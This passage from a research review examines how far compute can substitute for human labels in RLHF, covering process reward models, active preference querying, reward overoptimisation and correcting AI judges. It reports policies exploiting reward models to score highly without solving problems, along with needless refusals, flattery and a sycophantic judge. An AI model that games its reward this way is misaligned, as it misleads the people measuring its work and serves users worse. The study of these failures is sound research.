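Training on all 65,000 labelled examples further improved results on maths problems but made them worse in other subjects. Adding votes stopped helping sooner than adding labels, with eight votes hardly better than four. Labels and compute can therefore replace each other, and both still had some value at this point.

### Paying for every judgement

Unlike labels, longer judging costs money every time a team uses the verifier. One reinforcement learning run in Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, had 532 steps, each with 64 problems and eight solutions per problem, or about 272,000 solutions to judge. ThinkPRM's training examples averaged 1,037 tokens, so checks of that length would add about 280 million tokens. These would cost about $700 at the $2.50 per million tokens that Raghavendra and colleagues quote. That price is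 probably high for a model this small.

ThinkPRM used 704,000 fewer labels than the other verifier. For a single run, longer judging is therefore cheaper if a step label costs more than a tenth of a cent. After 100 runs, a label would have to cost more than ten cents. Labels from people who have to follow a mathematical argument usually cost more than that, so longer judging appears to save money even though the compute bill grows with each run.

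### Doing without step labels

Gadetsky's team removed the step labels altogether in May 2026. Their method uses a language model's probabilities to guess where a solution first goes wrong. It places a plus sign after each step before the suspected mistake and a minus sign after the mistake, then multiplies the probabilities the model gives to those signs.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 to a plus sign after each step in turn (invented numbers). The score for a first mistake at step 1 is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, which is also the score for no mistake at all. Step 2 has the highest score, so it is the best guess for where the first mistake occurs.

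The researchers score about 13 solutions together, so that the guesses about earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. Joint scoring can reward labelling every solution the same way, so they add a penalty for that. They use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model whose guesses get high joint scores. The finished model judges each solution separately and writes no reasoning, so the extra compute goes into training. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a version trained on the human labels. At $3 per processor-hour, the difference is about $30.

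To test the two versions, the researchers had a maths model write eight answers to each question and let the reward model choose one. The version without labels picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time, and the version with them 60.0%. The test hardly distinguishes good reward models from mediocre ones, so this is weak evidence that $30 of compute can replace the whole of PRM800K. Eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though at least one of the eight answers was correct for 69.1% of the questions.

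ProcessBench separates them better. The model without labels averaged about 48 across the benchmark's four parts. Rahman and colleagues list a score of 56.5 for a maths-specialised model half the size that had learned from PRM800K. Their own method scored 65.1. It started from the same 14-billion-parameter base model as Gadetsky's and used that base model for the checking too. Like Gadetsky's, it used no human labels, but it added written checks and 16 votes. The two studies trained on different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that longer judging recovers much of what a quick reading of the model's probabilities misses.

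Gadetsky and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the unsupervised reward model in reinforcement learning. Within 50 steps, one seven-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the reward model trained on human labels, earning high scores without solving problems. The same policy completed its training with the unsupervised reward model and showed no sign of exploiting it. The cause is still unclear.

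"Unsupervised" here means without labels for steps or final answers. The base model was already instruction-tuned, and that tuning may well have used other kinds of human feedback.

All these methods have an advantage in mathematics, because a model can often work out for itself whether a step is right. It can't work out in the same way which of two acceptable answers people would prefer, and no study here measures how much compute it would take to replace a human label on that kind of question. DeepSeek has nevertheless stopped using single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to check, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy now judges its own answers by reasoning with written scoring guides, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a minimal set of human annotations, but doesn't report how many it used or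 how many the old method would have needed to do as well.

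## Can compute make each human label worth more?

Developers can get more out of each human label by generating many possible questions and asking people only the most informative ones. In experiments at Google DeepMind, a method of this kind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, probably without generating more text overall. But a model supplied the labels in those experiments instead of people, and in some other experiments randomly chosen questions worked just as well.

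### What makes a question informative

In active querying, the policy generates several responses to each prompt instead of two. The developer estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each pair, then asks a person to label the pair that should improve the model most. The extra responses take compute but no human time.

A reward model's score doesn't show how reliable the score is. The usual remedy is an ensemble, which is a set of reward models (or small output networks attached to one shared model) with different random starting points. Their predictions converge where the labels collected so far settle a question and differ where they don't. Here is an invented example with four members:

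| Pair | Predicted probability that people prefer the first response | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00005 |
| Close call | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The average alone can't separate the close call from the unknown pair. All four members already predict that people will split evenly on the close call, so one more answer adds little. An answer on the unknown pair would show which members are wrong.

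Researchers disagree about which pairs to look for. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative. The Bradley-Terry formula gives some support for this, because the information one answer provides about the gap between two scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so the even split is about five times as informative.

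Near-ties are also the hardest pairs for people to judge, and someone who can't tell two behaviours apart can't give a useful label. *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, argues that earlier selection methods ignored this difficulty.

### Simulated robots and scripted teachers

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which clips to show people. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used compute in two other ways to reduce the number of questions people had to answer. Its agent first explored on its own, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips showed varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Each time the reward model changed, the method rescored all of the agent's past experience so the agent could keep learning from it.

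On simulated walking and running tasks, an agent trained with 1,400 answers did as well as one trained on the true reward. Choosing questions by uncertainty helped a four-legged robot learn to walk, but did not help on two simpler tasks.

Later methods tried to reduce the number of labels further. *SURF* (2022) had the reward model label additional clips itself when its confidence exceeded a threshold. *SENIOR* (2025) reports nearly 100% success at a door-lock task with 250 labels, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes another method, QPA, which chose questions to suit the current policy because questions that seem informative may not help the policy learn.

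This field counted queries, as the benchmark introduced in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows. It measures how well an agent performs with a fixed number of queries, relative to an agent trained on the true reward. It doesn't hold computation equal. It also doesn't count a person's time, because a program answers the queries using the task's true reward, so a query that would take a person a minute counts the same as one that would take a second.

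In *B-Pref*, uncertainty-based selection did best on the four-legged robot, even though more of its queries ended in ties. But both PEBBLE and an older method often performed poorly when the program answering queries got some wrong, for example 10%.

There is little evidence from real people. The PEBBLE researchers used 50 of their own answers to teach one simulated robot to do a backflip, and no trial took more than an hour of human time. The benchmark had no reward for backflips, so they couldn't measure how many labels the method saved. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot learning to open a window, and PEBBLE struggled even though the volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a rough guide.

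### Google DeepMind's experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested active querying on language models. Every policy started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from preferences. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, maths, science and other subjects. Each prompt yielded one choice between two responses, and the labels arrived in batches of 64. The team compared four algorithms:

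- Offline RLHF collects all the labels on the starting model's responses, then trains a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF does this in instalments. After every 400 batches, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far. The new policy then writes the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm asks about two of them at random.
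- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but uses an estimate of uncertainty to choose which two of the sixteen to ask about.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a 100-member ensemble. The members share the reward model's main network, and each adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a small trainable one. The fixed networks make the members' predictions differ until training on labels reduces the disagreement. All these additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

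Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that a person would choose the first response, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance for a person to label. In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a person's choice between them shows which reading people consider right.

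The policy also learns from pairs. For each one, the algorithm makes the first response more or less likely in proportion to

P(first over second) − 0.5 + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Suppose P is 0.7. Without the nudge, the first response gets a signal of +0.2. The algorithm also uses the pair in reverse order, which gives the second response −0.2, so the two signals cancel out. The nudge leaves a slight net push towards the responses the policy already writes.

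Without the nudge, the win rate in online training rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but neither worked as well as the nudge.

### How much of the gain is measured?

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the same win rate that offline RLHF reached with more than 200,000, a measured gain of over ten times. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier active methods at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

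The experiment used a simulator in place of human labelers. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored the two responses, and the simulator then chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The preferences weren't trivially easy to learn, because the choices were noisy and the reward model was much larger than the model being trained. But the noise followed exactly the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, which real disagreement may not. The same simulator scored the final responses, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have scored well. The 20,000 labels don't include the human labels used to build the simulator.

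The tenfold figure can't be credited to the choice of questions alone, because the comparison with offline RLHF also combines several improvements. Periodic and online RLHF both beat the offline method, and information-directed exploration did better still. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, likewise concludes that periodic and online RLHF help but don't match information-directed exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot curves for all four methods but don't quantify the gain of information-directed exploration over periodic or online RLHF.

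Online RLHF is the better comparison for that purpose, since it also generates sixteen responses per prompt and uses the nudge. Periodic RLHF was a weak baseline early in training because it first gets a new policy after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, it is still identical to offline RLHF. More frequent retraining would probably have helped but would have used more compute.

The paper's most striking number, a thousandfold gain at one million labels, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

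w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. At n = a the win rate is 50%, so the policy is level with the starting model. The shortfall from 100% then shrinks as labels accumulate, and a larger b makes it shrink faster. Extending both curves suggests that information-directed exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion.

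Setting the two formulas equal shows how fragile this is. The projected gain grows in proportion to

n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

where b₁ belongs to the new method and b₂ to offline RLHF. Getting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at one million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at one million labels would be about 70, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500.

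The formula also assumes that both methods keep approaching a 100% win rate, but either might level off sooner. One billion labels is 5,000 times the largest number tested. The thousandfold gain is a guess about what might happen if the trend continued, so I wouldn't use it in a budget.

### What the label saving costs in compute

Asghari and colleagues don't report how much compute each method used, but we can estimate it roughly from their description of the procedure. For each label, the new method generates 32 responses, 16 to choose a question and 16 more to a new prompt for training the policy. Offline RLHF generates four per label, two for the person to compare and two later for training the policy.

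With equal numbers of labels, then, the new method generates eight times as much text. With equal performance, it generates slightly less:

| Estimated from the described procedure | Offline RLHF, per label | New method, per label | Offline RLHF, 200,000 labels | New method, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 4 | 32 | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Ordered pairs used to update the policy | 2 | 8 | 400,000 | 160,000 |
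| Responses scored, apart from reward-model training | 2 | 48 | 400,000 | 960,000 |

The scoring figure is higher than the number of responses because the reward model changes after each batch and has to score the first sixteen responses again. Scoring a response is usually faster than generating it because the model can process all the words at once instead of writing them one by one.

The new method can save labels without generating more responses than offline RLHF, but the margin is narrow. It breaks even on responses when it cuts labels by a factor of eight. If real people answered less predictably than the simulator and the reduction fell to a factor of five, the method would need 40,000 labels and would generate 1.28 million responses, 60% more than offline RLHF.

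Labels account for far more of the cost than generation does. At the $0.67 per label estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using 180,000 fewer labels would save about $120,000. Generating 640,000 responses would cost $800, assuming an average of 500 tokens per response and a price of $2.50 per million tokens. Even a large error in the generation estimate would barely change the total cost.

The count doesn't capture all the compute used. Responses may differ in length between methods, and the table leaves out the training of the reward model and the ensemble, as well as the trial and error in developing all four algorithms. Periodic RLHF uses further compute because it starts from the beginning each time it retrains. By 200,000 labels, its retraining would have covered about 4.6 times as many batches as a single offline run.

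Waiting for annotators could be a bigger problem. Offline RLHF can send out all its questions at once, but the new method needs 64 answers before it can choose the next 64 questions. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes about 313 rounds. If annotators needed 15 minutes per round, the waiting would add more than three days to training. The simulator answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how that delay would affect the method.

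### When random questions do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO. The experiments trained models with up to seven billion parameters and used reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection had no consistent advantage. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3 1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 86% and 79%.

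Active selection did sometimes prevent training from collapsing. With two of the judges, some Gemma 2B runs that used random selection lost much of the model's general ability, while the runs that used active selection kept it.

Each round of active selection took 181 seconds on an H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this twentyfold overhead hard to justify. (They describe the amount of generation as matched, but their appendix lists generating the candidate pool as part of the extra overhead.) At $3 per hour, though, the extra 172 seconds costs about 14 cents, which is small next to the price of a human label. Active selection would pay for itself if it saved one label per round, but it saved none in these experiments.

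The selection rule may be partly responsible. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. They then chose the response pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied scores, whose outcomes the policy already predicted with confidence. They had no ensemble to distinguish close calls from pairs about which the existing labels provide little information. Their result is good evidence against this rule, but weaker evidence against the one Google DeepMind used.

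*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested more rules. Thirty models answered each prompt, an ensemble predicted the quality of the answers, and an AI judge labelled one pair per prompt. The researchers then used the labelled pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

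| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One large and one small model, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair to label produced a worse policy than choosing at random. The reward model was 1.9 points better than with random choice, just below the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Choosing pairs with a large plausible gap in quality worked much better for both the policy and the reward model. Rules that favoured such pairs produced better policies from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random choice did from 60,000.

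That saving required generating more responses. Thirty responses to each of 10,000 prompts make 300,000, while random selection needs two responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 120,000. The models in the pool differ greatly in size, so the number of responses is only a rough guide to compute.

The last row of the table is a reason to interpret these savings cautiously. The method there used no labels and assumed that a 32-billion-parameter model always writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It produced the best policy of all, so much of the benefit to the policy seems to come from the contrast between good and bad text, and little from the judge's choices. But it also produced by far the worst reward model.

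Uncertainty may have worked better at Google DeepMind partly because Asghari and colleagues could use different pairs to train the reward model and the policy. With DPO, each labelled pair has to provide both new information about preferences and a clear example of better and worse writing. Their reward model learned from the most uncertain pairs, while the policy learned partly from the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Using different pairs can't be the whole explanation, since large gaps also worked best for Melikidze's reward models.

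Even a good selection rule can choose only among the responses the policy generates. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse methods that favour responses whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In one example, the best of three responses is worth 1 and the others 0. If the algorithm hasn't tried the best response, it can keep collecting human comparisons of the two poor ones, which never show how either compares with the best.

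Li and Yan prove that this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. When the largest possible reward is ten times the weight on the penalty, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy remains far from the best policy for about 11,000 rounds. To avoid this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The proof covers a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts.

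Generating more candidates also reduces this risk. If the policy writes a certain kind of good answer 1% of the time, two samples will include one about 2% of the time, and sixteen will include one about 15% of the time. More samples don't help if the policy never writes such an answer, because people won't be asked about one.

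## What happens when optimisation grows and the labels stay fixed?

Past a certain point, more optimisation against the same labels makes a model worse. The policy produces more of the responses that the reward model overrates, so the measured reward keeps rising while the quality that people would see falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. Lambert lists flattery, constant apologies and needless refusals among its usual signs in early chatbots.

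*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with a policy that has only five possible answers:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reward model is nearly right about A, B and C, which make up 96% of what the policy writes. Its serious mistakes concern answers that labellers would hardly ever see. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives these averages:

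| Samples (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the winner is usually C. With 1,000, it is almost always E, and the policy does worse than it did with no optimisation.

### Measuring the peak

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model instead of people. This model had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a policy against each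 small reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten samples was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. (The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model slightly preferred to the sponge, so the gold model has faults of its own.)

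Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold score followed two simple formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, they are

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much the optimisation helps, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors undo that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

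The best-of-n formula multiplies out to αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

The gain at this peak is α²/(4β), and it falls back to zero at twice the distance. (The peak occurs at a distance of α/(2β), which a caption in the paper mislabels as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

To see how much compute is useful, recall that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to log n − 1. The best number of samples is therefore about

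n = exp(1 + α²/(4β²))

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. It is 1.20 with a tenth as many samples and 1.21 with ten times as many, so extra sampling near the peak wastes a lot of compute but does little harm. If a better reward model lowers β by 10%, the gain keeps rising until about 6,100 samples, more than four times as many, and peaks at 1.39.

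Over-optimising is easier with reinforcement learning. Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes d roughly proportional to the length of training. The formula reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak would lose all its gains.

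### What moves the peak

More labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also tested whether more training on the same labels would help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The last two runs used about the same compute, so the improvement came from the new labels.

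A larger reward model also helped. With the labels fixed at 90,000, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more labels. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak moves with the number of labels, but the formula from Aouad and colleagues gives one. The KL budget should grow only as fast as log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, this means the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of labels.

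The maximum gain also grows slowly with the number of labels. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as many labels would raise the maximum gain by only about 40% if the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of log M. The pattern held for reward models of three sizes, and also when noise reversed a third of the labels. Log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

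### Methods without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The team trained models with one to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When the KL constraint was loose, the best results came after only 25% of the labelled data, and further training made the summaries worse. Overoptimisation was mildest in the largest model.

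Later results are consistent with this. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* reports that most existing direct methods still overoptimised in 2025 when the KL constraint was weak. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. The win rate of an ensemble whose members each trained on a separate share of the same labels levelled off instead, though generation was slower. Using extra compute in this way can therefore prevent the drop without adding labels.

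Developers of full-scale models account for this peak in performance when they choose training settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports testing several dataset sizes and learning rates for preference tuning because performance improved up to a point that depended on the task and then got worse.

### Fresh labels

In the five-answer example, more labels on A, B and C would not reveal the mistake about E, but periodic RLHF can, because people label new responses after the policy starts producing E.

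*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with small models and a gold reward model in place of people. Each of four rounds added labels for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round this no longer happened. Some overoptimisation remained, however, and the gains had flattened after the third round.

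Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. But the collapse also disappeared when the training set stayed at its original size and contained only the newest labels, so the benefit came partly from which responses were labelled. Once a policy was overoptimised, further training often failed to recover it. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but repeated the compute.

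*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that the benefit of labels can depend heavily on which answers are labelled. Its AI judge tended to agree with users when they were wrong, and had an error rate of 45%. Labelling 256 of the base model's ordinary answers reduced the error only to about 37%. When a method called envelope sampling chose the answers, 64 labels reduced it to 23% and 256 labels to 2.3%.

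### Does RLHF scale?

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters and concluded that RLHF uses extra compute much less efficiently than pretraining does. Most of the tests covered maths, code and science questions.

Sampling more responses to each prompt during training helped mainly up to four responses. The policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before reinforcement learning. Training with a nine-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages were 53.5 with four and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, sixteen responses made the policy clearly worse, and the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one.

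Training on more prompts also brought little benefit. As the policy trained on over 200,000 prompts, its reward rose throughout, but its test results improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less. With the same reward model, a nine-billion-parameter policy improved by an average of 4.4% on reasoning tasks, and a 200-billion-parameter one by 1.9%.

These prompts had no labels, so the plateau doesn't show that adding labels helps little. When Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on more labelled maths solutions, it kept getting better at picking correct answers. Adding new questions improved it almost linearly and helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. But these labels marked answers as right or wrong, and labels of human preferences may not give the same result.

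*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same plateau on a larger scale at ByteDance. Increasing the number of prompts from one million to six million did not improve the model, and test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps before declining. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's response above a reference answer that should have been hard to beat. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference answers, and that the highest-scoring ones exploited the reward model most severely. Keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, and training on maths and code first, produced a better model than the original million prompts alone.

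Other results suggest that the plateau can come later. *BroRL* (2025) reports continued gains from hundreds of responses per prompt on tasks with checkable answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with eight responses to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. For open-ended chat, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the win rate on a standard test from 34.8% to 61.2%. The runs with more prompts also trained for longer, and 5,000 is far below the 200,000 that Hou's team used, so this result is compatible with theirs.

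Checkable answers postpone the limit because a correct checker has no errors to exploit, but they don't remove it. The starting model in *RLVE* (2025) had stopped improving on a set of 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 processor-hours on that set raised its average score by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 processor-hours on newly built tasks raised it by 3.37. Making good use of more compute required new problems there, much as it requires new labels in preference learning. A poor checker is also no better than a poor reward model. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), when a model was trained with a rule-based checker on questions from many subjects, its accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 examples to 18.0% with 80,000.

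### When extra compute needs extra labels

Labels and compute are complements when the compute goes into optimising a policy against a fixed reward model or a fixed set of labelled pairs. More labels make more optimisation worthwhile. Without more labels, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes the policy worse. Past the peak in performance, the exchange rate between labels and compute changes sign, because a developer who loses some labels should train less.

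Compute can still replace labels if it improves the reward. Gao's larger reward models did this with the same 90,000 labels, and AI labels or longer judging can also do this where the judge is accurate. If the judge has systematic errors, though, the policy will learn to exploit those as well.

A late decline in quality can have causes other than a shortage of labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented one with their affirmative nudge, a change to the training rule that needed no new labels. A developer can test whether labels are the constraint by adding a batch of fresh labels on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model, and checking whether the peak in quality moves, which would show that they were.

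The evidence for a peak is strong. The peak appears with best-of-n sampling, PPO and DPO, and in both tiny models and ByteDance's models of about 25 billion parameters. Its position is much harder to predict. Gao, Wolf and Aouad all used a gold model in place of human labellers, who make mistakes that a gold model doesn't. None of these papers gives the right amount of optimisation for 10,000 human labels, so a developer has to find it by testing.

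## How many human labels does checking the result require?

Value learning researchers use some human labels to train the reward model or the policy, and others to check whether the training worked. A method that trains without human labels can still need them for evaluation. For example, when researchers tried to reproduce the self-labelling method ICM, they needed correct labels to detect that its accuracy had collapsed partway through.

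Evaluating one model usually takes far fewer labels than training it, but each new model needs its own. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 human labels, because 95% of samples of n labels give a win rate within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of the true one. At Lee's price of $0.67 per label, they cost about $715. *Balancing the Budget* involved over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, and checking all of them this precisely would have taken more than a million labels.

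An AI judge can check the result much more cheaply, but here too, collecting more of its labels doesn't remove its bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using only one AI judge's scores. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

High agreement between an LLM judge and people doesn't prevent false positives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that the risk of a false positive was often greatest when the usual measures of agreement for numerical scores were "almost perfect".

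### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's bias and remove it. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and people label a random sample that the judge labels too. The estimate is then

average human label + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the human-labelled sample)

Suppose people label 400 pairs and prefer the new model's response on 58% of them. The judge prefers it on 66% of the same 400 pairs and on 68% of 20,000 others. The judge's lower figure on the 400 pairs suggests that they happened to be slightly unfavourable to the new model, so the human figure is probably a little low. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 58 + (68 − 66) = 60%. The judge's tendency to favour the new model appears in both averages and cancels out.

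The number λ controls how much the judge can move the estimate, and at zero only the human labels count. To find the best value, let Y be the human label on a pair and F the judge's label, with standard deviations σ_Y and σ_F and correlation ρ. With unlimited AI labels, the judge's average on the large set has no sampling error. The variance of the estimate from n human labels is then

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²) / n

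This is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_F, which gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n

Human labels alone would give a variance of σ_Y²/n. The AI labels therefore multiply the variance by 1 − ρ², so n human labels combined with the AI labels give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

| Correlation between human and AI labels | Each human label does the work of | Human labels that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
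| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 20 |

Most of this gain takes little compute. With n human labels and N AI labels on other pairs, the formula still holds if ρ² is multiplied by N/(N + n). At a correlation of 0.7, ten AI labels for every human one make each human label worth 1.80, and unlimited AI labels raise that only to 1.96. To improve on that, the developer needs a better judge or more human labels.

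### What the formula assumes

The items people label have to be a random sample from the population the developer cares about. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the tuning of λ, assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are independent draws from the same distribution. If people label only short, easy conversations, the correction removes the judge's bias on those but may miss a different bias on long, difficult ones. For the same reason, a developer can't simply reuse the targeted labels from a method like RLTHF, which sends people the pairs the AI has probably got wrong.

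The developer can give some items a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know each item's chance and weight the labels accordingly. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for choosing which items to send to the expensive rater while keeping the estimate unbiased.

Humans also have to label answers from the model being tested, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler also tested a related correction that saves labels by applying error rates measured on one model to both models being compared. On the biology questions, this produced a confident estimate that the worse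 model was better.

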